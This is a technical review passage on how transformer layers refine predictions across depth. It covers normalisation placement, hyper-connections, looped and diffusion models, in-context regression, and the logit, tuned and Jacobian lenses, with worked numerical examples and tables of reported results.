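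Post-norm also distorts the cosines that researchers use to detect erasure. In this example, the update (the state after a layer minus the state before it) is $-0.29h_l + 0.71f_l$. Its cosine with $h_l$ is −0.38, and neighbouring updates have a cosine of −0.15, although no layer responds to anything another layer wrote.

In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the variance of the states (the average squared size of their components) in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters. The variance grew linearly with depth at the start of training, as in the example, but exponentially later in training. Exponential growth requires the updates to grow too. If each update were half as long as the current state and at right angles to it, the state's squared length would grow 87-fold over 20 layers, but every layer would still turn the state by 27 degrees.

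So a fast-growing stream doesn't show that late layers do little. The length of each layer's update relative to the stream is more informative, and in Llama 3.1 70B this ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues explain that a model could offset the stream's growth by learning larger weights in later layers, but that weight decay discourages this.

### Does pre-norm waste the later layers?

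Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the small contribution of deep layers to pre-norm. When they removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, removing a layer after about the 18th often barely changed accuracy on MMLU. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, it was the early layers that could be removed with little effect. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, though, and as the previous section described, such tests can make deep layers look less important than they are.

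BERT also has a different training task, so a further test compared two language models of 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. The same reversal appeared, with the pre-norm model able to lose almost any single layer after the first and the post-norm model depending most on its deep layers. This is good evidence that the placement of normalisation affects where in a network neighbouring layers take similar steps.

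Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. Normalisation divides by the size of the state, so a layer responds less to a given change when the state is large. They argue that deep layers therefore barely change the state if its variance grows exponentially. But they treat the size of the weights as constant, in which case the updates in the example above make the variance grow only linearly.

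The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. At first, this should make late updates even smaller relative to the stream. If each update shrinks in proportion to its input, the 64th falls from 12.5% to about 5% of the stream's length. After training, however, the models had lower perplexity, and removing deep layers did more damage than in the pre-norm model. The benefit must come from what the layers learn under this scaling, since the scaling itself reduces late updates.

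*Mix-LN* (2024) offers another compromise, with post-norm in the early layers and pre-norm in the rest. These are the perplexities that Sun and colleagues report:

| Design | 130 million parameters | 250 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 26.73 | 21.92 | 17.02 |
| Post-norm | 26.95 | Training failed | Training failed |
| Mix-LN | 26.07 | 21.39 | Training failed |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 | 15.71 |

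All designs used the same learning rate at a given size, which puts post-norm at a disadvantage because it works best with lower rates.

Peri-LN, which Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use, normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{norm}\big(f_l(\mathrm{norm}(h_l))\big)$$

In Peri-LN models, all updates have about the same size, apart from a learned scale, so the variance grows roughly linearly with depth. By the calculation above, late updates should then become small relative to the state. But Kim and colleagues found that, after training, neighbouring states were more alike in pre-norm models than in Peri-LN models. The learned scales changed with depth, so the Peri-LN models could adjust how much each layer contributed. The Peri-LN models also reached a lower loss than the pre-norm models, for example 3.11 instead of 3.20 at 3.2 billion parameters.

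Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, dispute that a growing stream is a defect. In 16 pretrained models, they found that the learned scales inside the normalisation layers change in size and direction with depth, which could indicate each layer's rough position in the network. Their method replaces these scales with a shared vector that varies with the layer number according to a simple formula. The models trained with this method reduced what each block read from the stream and amplified what it wrote. The stream's variance was 4 to 100 times that of the same design without the method, but the loss was lower.

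They also trained narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and pre-norm stopped improving after 256, while their own method kept improving almost without interruption up to 512. Amplifying the writes lets late updates grow with the stream, so these results fit the view that an update's length relative to the stream matters more than the stream's total size.

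Training also affects how a model uses its depth, even when the architecture stays the same. According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), models that gain layers during training rely more on their later layers than models trained at full depth from the start. This was true with and without LayerNorm Scaling.

### Which state counts when there are several streams?

Newer designs change the stream itself. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, typically four. If each row of the matrix $X_l$ is one stream, a layer computes

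$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\, f_l(r_l X_l)$$

The weights $r_l$ combine the streams into a single vector, from which the layer computes one update. The weights $w_l$ determine how much of that update each stream receives, and the matrix $M_l$ mixes the old streams with each other. All these weights can depend on the token.

The mixing can make training unstable, because information from early layers passes through the product of all later mixing matrices. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that this product amplified signals up to 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. Their solution requires every entry of $M_l$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to 1. DeepSeek, where they work, now uses it in its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models.

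With this constraint, mixing can't change the average of the streams. If $\bar{h}_l$ is that average and $\bar{w}_l$ the average of the write weights, then

$$\bar{h}_{l+1} = \bar{h}_l + \bar{w}_l\, f_l(r_l X_l)$$

The average therefore accumulates updates just as an ordinary residual stream does, but mixing can shrink the differences between streams. For example, if each of two streams keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% of the other at every layer, their difference is multiplied by 0.8 each time. After ten layers, only about 11% remains unless new updates restore it.

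Having multiple streams also makes it unclear which vector a lens should read. Suppose one stream is (2, 0) and the other is (0, 2), where the coordinates are the logits for tokens A and B. The average gives A a probability of 0.50. A layer that reads the streams with weights 0.9 and 0.1 receives (1.8, 0.2), which gives A a probability of 0.83, while a layer with the weights swapped receives (0.2, 1.8), which gives A a probability of 0.17. All three readings describe the same point in the network, so a test of convergence has to specify which combination it uses. Similarly, a test of shared coordinates has to check whether a direction means the same thing across streams as well as across layers.

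In practice, a model may use mostly one stream. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied small language models with four streams and a version of DeepSeek's constraint that takes less computation. One stream supplied most of what the layers read, received most of what they wrote and grew much longer than the others. After the early layers, the streams hardly mixed. Training models with mixing switched off in five of every six layers changed perplexity from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. In such models, a lens might work almost as well on the dominant stream as it does on an ordinary transformer.

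The suspected cause of the inequality between streams is that they usually start as identical copies. A small early advantage for one stream can grow, because a stream with a larger norm contributes more to the layers' input. Giving the streams slightly different initial scales made them more equal and improved perplexity.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, found a less one-sided division in a model with 781 million parameters. They set two of its four streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of the two and measured how much of the damage to the output this repaired. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81%, so each could largely replace the other. Streams 1 and 3 had similar contents, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82% while restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%. Readouts from two streams can therefore look similar even if the model relies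 on one more than the other.

Streams can also differ by design. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, so a draft of the next token might be in only one of them.

### Layers that choose which updates to read

Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, removes the running sum altogether. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the team wanted to prevent the shrinking share of each layer in a pre-norm stream, which they call dilution. Each layer instead reads a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. In the formulation given by *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $l$ is

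$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} \propto \exp\big(q_l \cdot \mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of the $i$-th layer, and $q_l$ is layer $l$'s learned vector. The layer scores each earlier output against $q_l$, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages the outputs with those weights. An ordinary residual network gives every earlier output a weight of 1.

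This breaks the link between a layer's output and the change in the state. Suppose the embedding is (2, 0) and the first layer outputs (0, 2), again with the logits for A and B as coordinates. If the second layer weights these vectors 0.8 and 0.2, its input is (1.6, 0.4), which gives A a probability of 0.77. If the second layer then outputs zero and the third layer weights the three vectors 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the third layer's input is (0.2, 1.6). The probability of A falls to 0.20, so the apparent answer changes from A to B even though the second layer added nothing.

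The update, defined as the state after a layer minus the state before it, is therefore no longer the layer's own contribution. Tests of descent or of the cosine between neighbouring updates would have to use the outputs $v_i$ instead. Persistence also splits into two properties: whether an output remains available and whether later layers use it. Every output remains available unchanged, so no later layer can erase it, but one layer can leave it out and a later one can use it again.

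Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a version that groups layers into blocks. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter model, each block covers four transformer layers. The outputs inside a block add up as usual, and later layers select from the totals of the finished blocks and the current partial sum. The ordinary tests still make sense for that partial sum, but not across blocks.

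If layers chose among running totals instead of separate outputs, the choice would become harder with depth, because neighbouring totals contain nearly the same updates and so receive nearly the same scores. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that, in a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers when layers chose among running totals, compared with about 0.6 when they chose among separate updates. It presents the running-total version as the Kimi team's method. But *Depth Memory* and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) both give formulas in which that method already uses separate outputs, so the result may not apply to it.

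### Writing later updates back

A standard transformer can't use the output of its later layers to revise the output of its earlier layers for the same token. In 2026, researchers tried adding this kind of feedback to pretrained models without changing their weights. One method, Recirculation, takes the state at a later layer, rescales it to the norm of an earlier state, adds some of it to that earlier state and runs the following layers again. *Write Back the Δ* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending back only the difference between the two states, which is the sum of the updates made by the layers between them.

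They compared the options on 64 passages of 512 tokens, with the same strength for each option within a model. These are the perplexities for two of the four models:

| Vector written back | Gemma3-4B, layer 18 to 9 | Qwen3-4B, layer 26 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.69 | 25.56 |
| Earlier state | 23.90 | 25.60 |
| Later state | 22.79 | 24.63 |
| Difference between the states | 21.86 | 24.03 |

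The improvement is evidence that the earlier and later layers share coordinates, at least in part, across 9 to 13 layers. If the later layers wrote in completely different coordinates, their updates should have been little better than noise to the earlier ones.

The difference may work better than the full later state partly because it delivers more new information at the same nominal strength. Suppose the earlier state has length 1 and the updates in between add a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. After both are rescaled to length 1, the later state has a component of only 0.45 in the new direction, while the difference has a component of 1, more than twice as much.

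Ye and colleagues also trained a small network to choose which differences to send back and where. It raised average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.1 to 2.3 points, and by 4.7 points on questions that combine several facts. This is consistent with what Biran and colleagues found, that copying a later state into an earlier layer could correct a model's wrong answers to two-hop questions. A second pass may help on such questions by letting the model look up a fact it reached too late in the first, in which case the gain would come more from combining facts than from refining a draft answer.

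### When the same block runs again

Looped models apply the same block of layers on every pass. The state at the start of each pass must therefore be in a form that the same weights can use, which encourages shared coordinates from one pass to the next. Layers within the block can still use different coordinates, and in the cycles that Blayney and colleagues found, their states remain different from one another.

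Repeating a block doesn't guarantee that the state converges, and convergence is useful only if the final state depends on the input. Suppose a block halves the state on every pass. The state approaches 0 for every input, so the result contains no information about the input. If the block also adds the input on every pass, then for an input of 1 the state approaches 2 from any starting point. From 0, the state goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and from 10 it goes to 6, 4, 3 and so on. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, similarly starts from a random vector and feeds the embedded input into its repeated block on every pass.

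Aleksandrov, Kurmanji and colleagues (2025), in *Abbie*, compared three ways of looping in models with up to 350 million parameters. The first fed the block's output straight back into it, relying on the block's ordinary residual connections to preserve the input. The second added the block's input to its output before the next pass. The third was their own implementation of Huginn's method. On 16 test examples, the first had not settled after 32 passes, while the other two reached a steady state.

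The second method could settle for a reason unrelated to the answer. If the block's layers add $\Delta_k$ in total during pass $k$, the extra connection gives

$$h_{k+1} = 2h_k + \Delta_k$$

The state can stop changing if the block learns a $\Delta_k$ that cancels the extra copy. Even without this cancellation, the state's direction will settle if $\Delta_k$ stays about the same length while the state doubles, because the updates are diluted as in pre-norm, but much faster. If the starting state and the updates all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, successive passes turn the state by about 27, 13, 6 and 3 degrees.

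A steady state is therefore weak evidence of refinement unless the predictions also improve. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained the second kind of model with only two passes and report that its accuracy on several benchmarks kept improving when they ran more. The later passes must have done something useful, even if their effect eventually faded.

In a student project from January 2026, Tristan von Busch used the logit lens, and a version adapted to the model, to decode Huginn's states during arithmetic and logic problems. Some of the decoded answers changed from wrong to right over successive passes. The analysis was qualitative and the states were only sometimes readable, so the project shows that such corrections can occur but not how common they are.

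Looping doesn't always beat separate layers. When trained to predict the questions as well as the answers, MoEUT, the looped model that Csordás and colleagues trained on arithmetic, scored 36% on a set of longer multiplication and division problems, while a standard transformer scored 41%. When both were trained to predict only the answers, MoEUT scored 63% and the transformer 48%. A looped architecture may make it easier to reuse a calculation, but what the model learns also depends on the training objective.

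### Looping an ordinary model

Lys and colleagues looped layers of ordinary models without retraining them. Averaging the looped states with the original state helped two Gemma 2 models slightly but gave mixed results for Llama 3 8B. Normalisation may explain some of this difference. Gemma 2 normalises the outputs of its sublayers, which limits how far another pass can push the state, whereas Llama 3 normalises only the inputs. But the two families differ in many other ways, and three models are too few to isolate the cause.

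Averaging all the states equally produced its largest gain on GSM8K, where the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a stated margin of error of 1.2 points. Random noise of the same size as the looped change usually left accuracy the same or slightly lower. This suggests that the direction of the change matters, but the gains are too small to be sure.

Averaging also undoes most of the effect of the extra passes. Suppose the looped layers add the same vector on every pass. Without averaging, three passes move the state by three times that vector. If the model instead replaces the state after each pass with the average of the original state and every pass's output so far, the state's total movement after one, two and three passes is 0.5, 0.83 and 1.08 times the vector. Three passes with averaging therefore move the state only slightly further than one pass without it.

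## How do the training objective and the data change the pattern?

Training should favor layer-by-layer refinement most when repeating one improvement solves the task. Linear regression on examples in the prompt is such a task. The model receives several inputs with their outputs, then a new input, and has to predict its output. Every prompt follows a different linear rule, so the model can't memorise the answers and has to work out the rule in a single pass. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from the prompt while its weights stay the same.

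### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the output at $x = 3$. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error starts from a weight $w$ of 0 and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The prediction at $x = 3$ goes from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, approaching the correct value of 6.

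von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can take exactly such a step. The layer never stores $w$. Instead, the token for each example holds its input $x_i$ and its remaining error $r_i$, which starts at $y_i$. The layer changes the prediction for an input $x$ by

$$\eta \sum_i r_i\, x_i\, x$$

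In the first layer the errors are 2 and 4, so the prediction at 3 rises by 0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3. The layer applies the same formula to the examples and subtracts the results from their errors, which fall to 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 1.5, and the third adds 0.75.

Training finds this solution. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten input dimensions, its weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with a damping factor, kept lowering the loss as gradient descent did. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this kind, one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do.

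This is the clearest case of refinement so far, because each update depends on the error that remains. But the model stores those errors at the example tokens, not at the token where the prediction forms. If an experimenter raised the prediction from 3 to 4 after the first layer and changed nothing else, later layers would still add 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and the prediction would approach 7. The later layers would correct for the change only if the experimenter also set the errors to 2/3 and 4/3, the values that fit a prediction of 4. They would then add 2 in total and bring the prediction to 6. So an experiment that changes the prediction at only one token can miss refinement.

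### Faster than gradient descent

Trained models with several layers generally did better than gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a 12-layer model with ordinary softmax attention, trained on linear regression prompts with up to 40 examples and 20 input dimensions. They trained a new readout for each layer and found that predictions improved with depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method.

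The two-point example shows how fast that is. The exact weight is 10/5, where 10 is the sum of $x_i y_i$ and 5 is the sum of $x_i^2$. Newton's method improves an estimate $m$ of 1/5 by the rule

$$m \leftarrow 2m - 5m^2$$

Starting from $m = 0.1$, three Newton iterations give 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, so the weight $10m$ rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent needs four steps to reach 1.875 and eight to reach 1.992. Each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so three iterations per layer would multiply that number by eight at every layer.

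Fu and colleagues also tried data in which some directions varied far more than others. Gradient descent then took about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer model still kept pace with Newton's method. They don't claim that the model runs Newton's method specifically, since a related method also matched the model. The last few layers changed the answer little because it was already almost exact. An iterative method should behave this way, but the image classifiers that Lippl and colleagues tested did not when their blocks ran again.

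The task alone doesn't make predictions improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the same problems, and its predictions didn't improve this way. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads the examples one at a time into a limited memory.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the regression models were trained only on lists of examples, while language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of their training. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are much denser. A gradient step on all the examples also gives the same result whatever their order, whereas LLaMA's predictions change with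 the order.

Their point about training is the strongest of these objections. A rotation of the model's coordinates could obscure a sparse construction by filling the matrices with non-zero numbers while leaving the computation the same. Sensitivity to order rules out exact gradient descent, but not a method that improves its answer step by step while favouring some positions. Shen and colleagues themselves call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

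### Good predictions that the decoder can't read

Tabular foundation models are closer to practical use than the regression models. They receive a table with labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows in one pass, so their training task is also in-context learning. Balef and colleagues studied six of these models on 49 binary classification tasks and found that decoders retrained for each layer could use early states that the original decoder could not.

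A retrained decoder shows whether a state contains the information needed for a good prediction. The original decoder, which a logit lens uses, shows whether that information is already in the output's coordinates. In two of the models, TabPFN(v2) and TabPFN(2.5), the original decoder's predictions keep improving for a range of layers after those of the retrained decoders have stopped. Those layers mostly seem to move a finished answer into the output's coordinates. So a model can converge early, before its answer is in those coordinates, and an improving logit-lens curve can reflect a change of coordinates instead of a better answer.

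A retrained decoder can do some of the remaining computation itself, so a good score at an early layer doesn't prove that the model has finished working out its answer by then.

Even with retrained decoders, performance in all six models rose abruptly at some depth, and only some models kept improving gradually afterwards. In another test, simple classifiers trained on one layer's states worked better on later layers than on earlier ones. This suggests that layers keep the old features roughly where they were and add new ones. Early states can therefore be hard to read even if nothing gets rotated, because a decoder trained on the final layer's states may rely on features that they don't have yet.

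Balef and colleagues then trained three small models of the same design: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that applied a single layer up to six times. The looped model had 20% of the six-layer model's parameters but performed almost identically, while the single layer without looping did clearly worse. The looped model's decoder also worked on its intermediate states without retraining, so looping also produced shared coordinates. All three small models still did worse than TabPFN(2.5).

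### Training a model to be readable

Ordinary language-model training scores only the prediction from the last layer. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the middle of the network by training a 24-layer model from scratch and applying its output head after layer 12 as well as layer 24. As training went on, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell at layer 24 but rose drastically at layer 12.

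Released models show the same trend. When the model's own output head reads the middle layer of Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, the perplexity is 1,900. For Llama 3 8B, which trained on several times as many tokens, it is 110,000. A uniform guess over Llama 3's vocabulary would score about 128,000, so the output head can extract almost nothing from that layer. The trend counts against the idea that training on the final loss gradually pushes a readable answer into earlier layers. The middle states may still contain useful predictions in other coordinates, as those of the tabular models do.

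LayerSkip changes the objective so that intermediate states have to be readable. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ be the loss from applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the state $h_l$. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} c_l\,\mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

The weights $c_l$ add up to 1 and grow with depth. Ordinary training is the special case in which $c_L$ is 1 and all the others are 0. Elhoushi and colleagues include only some of the layers at each training step, to save computation and protect the last layer's accuracy. They also skip layers at random during training, later ones more often, so that the model depends less on them. These are the perplexities on Wikipedia before and after further training with this method:

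| Model | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after | Last layer, before | Last layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 507 | 10.5 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 110,000 | 12.2 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 218,000 | 22.1 | 8.52 | 8.38 |

Making a model's middle states readable barely raises perplexity but reduces accuracy on some tests. On the MMLU exam questions, the full Llama 3 8B model fell from 66.5% to 60.5%, and Llama 2 7B fell from 46.0% to 43.1%.

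An intermediate state can also be readable before the answer is finished. When Llama 2 7B answered open factual questions from NaturalQuestions using only its first 16 layers, the new training raised its accuracy from 0.06% to 4.1%, but using all 32 layers gave 23.2%. The upper layers were therefore doing more than translating an answer into readable form. A narrow task needs much less depth. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, and it got 62.9% of them exactly right when it stopped after layer 6, compared with 82.9% for the full model.

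Image classifiers are also trained with a loss only at the end, yet in the network that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, the final classifier could decode every state in the last stage. One plausible reason for the difference from language models is that an image classifier only has to choose one of a fixed set of classes. A language model's state at each token has to help predict the next token and also supply information used at later tokens, and these two functions can compete for the same coordinates.

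### Refinement over steps instead of layers

Diffusion language models are designed to refine their output over repeated passes through the whole network. A typical one starts from a text made entirely of masks. At each step it runs all its layers, predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, and fills some of them in. We can't infer from this process what the layers do within one pass.

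*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the logit lens to four such models and recorded how often the top guess at a layer matched the token in the finished text. These are the results for MDLM, a 12-block model with 124 million parameters:

| After block | First step | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
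| 11 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

The paper concludes that every layer contributes to a gradually forming prediction, but part of the increase in agreement comes from tokens that are already visible, which the model only has to copy. If half the tokens were visible and the model copied them all, agreement would be at least 50% whatever it predicted for the rest. At positions that were still masked, agreement in the last block reached only 53.1% by the end. At the first step, when every position was masked, agreement didn't rise after block 5. The later blocks can still be useful, because the finished text also depends on which tokens the model picks in later steps.

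In two larger models, the final tokens appeared abruptly, at layer 22 of 28 in Dream-7B and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA-8B. *Steering Without Breaking* attributes the contrast to size, but the models also differ in how they were built and how the lens decodes them. MDLM's output head adjusts the state according to how much of the text is masked. Without that adjustment, the lens never exceeded 8% agreement at any layer, so the adjustment is an essential part of the decoder. SEDD, which has the same basic architecture but a different training loss, reached 72% without it. The objective can therefore change how much a plain lens can decode, even when the architecture is nearly the same.

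### Which layers can a diffusion model do without?

LLaDA's designers trained it as a diffusion model from the start, whereas Dream began as Qwen2.5, an ordinary next-token model. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared all three. They skipped the layers that changed the state's direction least, never two in a row, and measured accuracy on the maths problems of GSM8K:

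| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 74% | 3% | 4% |

LLaDA still scored 74% when eight of its 32 layers were skipped. Most of the layers that could be skipped were in roughly the first half of the network, where neighbouring states had a cosine similarity above 0.95. But when Goel and colleagues allowed neighbouring layers to be skipped, skipping eight left the model with only 40% of its original accuracy. This fits the claim that layers take similar steps quite well, since a layer's neighbours can compensate for its absence but not for a longer gap.

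The cosines alone would be weak evidence. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces the similarity of LLaDA's early layers to one very large activation that suppresses the other components of the state. If one component is 10 in two neighbouring states, and the rest of each state has length 1, the cosine is 0.99 even when the remaining parts are perpendicular. The skipping results don't have this problem, because they measure the effect on the answers.

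Dream has a diffusion objective, as LLaDA does, but it collapses much as Qwen2.5 does, and its layer-by-layer similarities closely follow Qwen2.5's. The diffusion objective alone therefore doesn't seem to explain LLaDA's robustness. A model's starting point seems to matter at least as much as its later training. LLaDA is also the only large model in the comparison that trained on diffusion from scratch, so its pattern could have another cause. Later training still has some effect. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that converting next-token models to masked diffusion shifts computation toward earlier layers and makes individual components less specialised.

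Older masked models such as BERT don't help isolate the effect of the training objective, because they also use post-norm, which by itself changes which layers can be removed without much loss in performance.

### Examples with false labels

The pattern can also change within one trained model, depending on the text. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 classified examples, followed by a new case to classify. In some prompts they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labeling every positive review "negative". They used the logit lens to read the models' answers at each layer.

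Up to a certain depth, accuracy was about the same with true and false labels. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with true labels and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. To find the cause, they removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and averaged the accuracy over 14 datasets:

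| Part removed after layer 16 | False labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention is clearly responsible in GPT-J. Some of its late heads attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the gap between prompts with true and false labels, and barely hurt performance when the labels were true. The effect was weaker in other models. Removing the late layers gained 2.7 points in GPT2-XL but only 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, and the GPT-NeoX gain is within the margin of error.

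*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found overthinking on all of its tasks. On most of its datasets, stopping at an earlier layer gave better answers than running the full model when the context was harmful.

An answer that gets worse with depth doesn't necessarily refute refinement, because the result depends on which answer counts as right. The model is trained to predict how a text continues, and after 40 consistently mislabelled reviews, another wrong label is a reasonable prediction. Suppose the probability of the true label falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the late layers, while that of the label that fits the examples rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The loss on the true label then rises from 0.51 to 1.20 and the loss on the other label falls from 0.92 to 0.36, so these updates pass the descent test only if the target is the label that fits the examples.

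GPT-J's errors support this reading. On datasets with more than two labels, it increasingly predicted the wrong label that the examples implied, not a random one. The late layers were improving the prediction of the text, and the early layers gave more accurate labels only because they had not yet used the false pattern.

### Text the model knows by heart

The LayerSkip measurements also allow a comparison between kinds of text. After the extra training, the output head can decode the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, so a drop in loss between layers 16 and 32 should mostly reflect the upper half's contribution. The last column gives that drop, the difference between the two log perplexities.

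| Text | Perplexity at layer 16 | Perplexity at layer 32 | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.75 | 2.37 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia | 12.2 | 5.38 | 0.82 |
| Selected books | 8.86 | 1.05 | 2.13 |

A perplexity of 1.05 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 95%. Ordinary prose is less predictable than that, so the model has almost certainly memorised much of these books. Yet at layer 16 it predicts them only a little better than it predicts Wikipedia, and nearly all of the final difference comes from the upper half of the network.

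For memorised text, the early layers seem to make predictions that would suit any similar prose, and later layers seem to retrieve the exact wording. Predictions for common words settle early, so memorised text doesn't seem to be simply easy to predict. The loss still falls with depth, but the late layers are adding information rather than correcting small errors in an earlier prediction. Some of the gap between layer 16 and the last layer could also come from the training, which gives layer 16 less weight and so leaves its readout less accurate.

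## What do the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses assume?

Few language models have had training like LayerSkip's, which makes the middle layers readable. To read an ordinary model, researchers need a lens that stands in for all the layers between an intermediate state and the output. The three main lenses replace those layers with one fixed map:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

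Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$, which are the same for every text. The lenses differ only in how they choose the two:

| Lens | Matrix $A_l$ | Vector $b_l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity (no change) | Zero |
| Tuned lens | Trained to match the final output | Trained along with $A_l$ |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative of the final state | Zero |

To train a tuned lens, researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence

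$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_l)\big]$$

where $p_L$ is the model's final output and $q_l$ is the readout at layer $l$. The target is the model's own output, not the word that actually came next, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts that the model doesn't use.

The Jacobian lens has no such target. Its matrix is

$$A_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

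Each derivative is a Jacobian that relates the state at position $t$ to the final state at the same or a later position $t'$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced this lens, averages the derivatives over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. For a residual stream with 4,096 components, this takes 4,096 backward passes per sequence, but the average only has to be computed once per model. A Jacobian lens computed from ten sequences was already better than the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediate results.

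The released code differs slightly from the formula. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sums the effects on later positions rather than averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions because their statistics are unusual. An overall difference in scale doesn't matter, since the normalisation removes it.

### Which tests does each lens rely on?

The logit lens assumes persistence as well as shared coordinates, because anything that later layers erase would appear in the readout but not in the output. Treating the readout as a draft of the answer also assumes convergence.

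The tuned lens doesn't require shared coordinates or persistence. It requires only that an affine map can capture the relationship between the state and the final output, and that this relationship holds across the training texts. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the final output, a smooth approach to that output is weaker evidence of refinement than it would be from a lens without that training.

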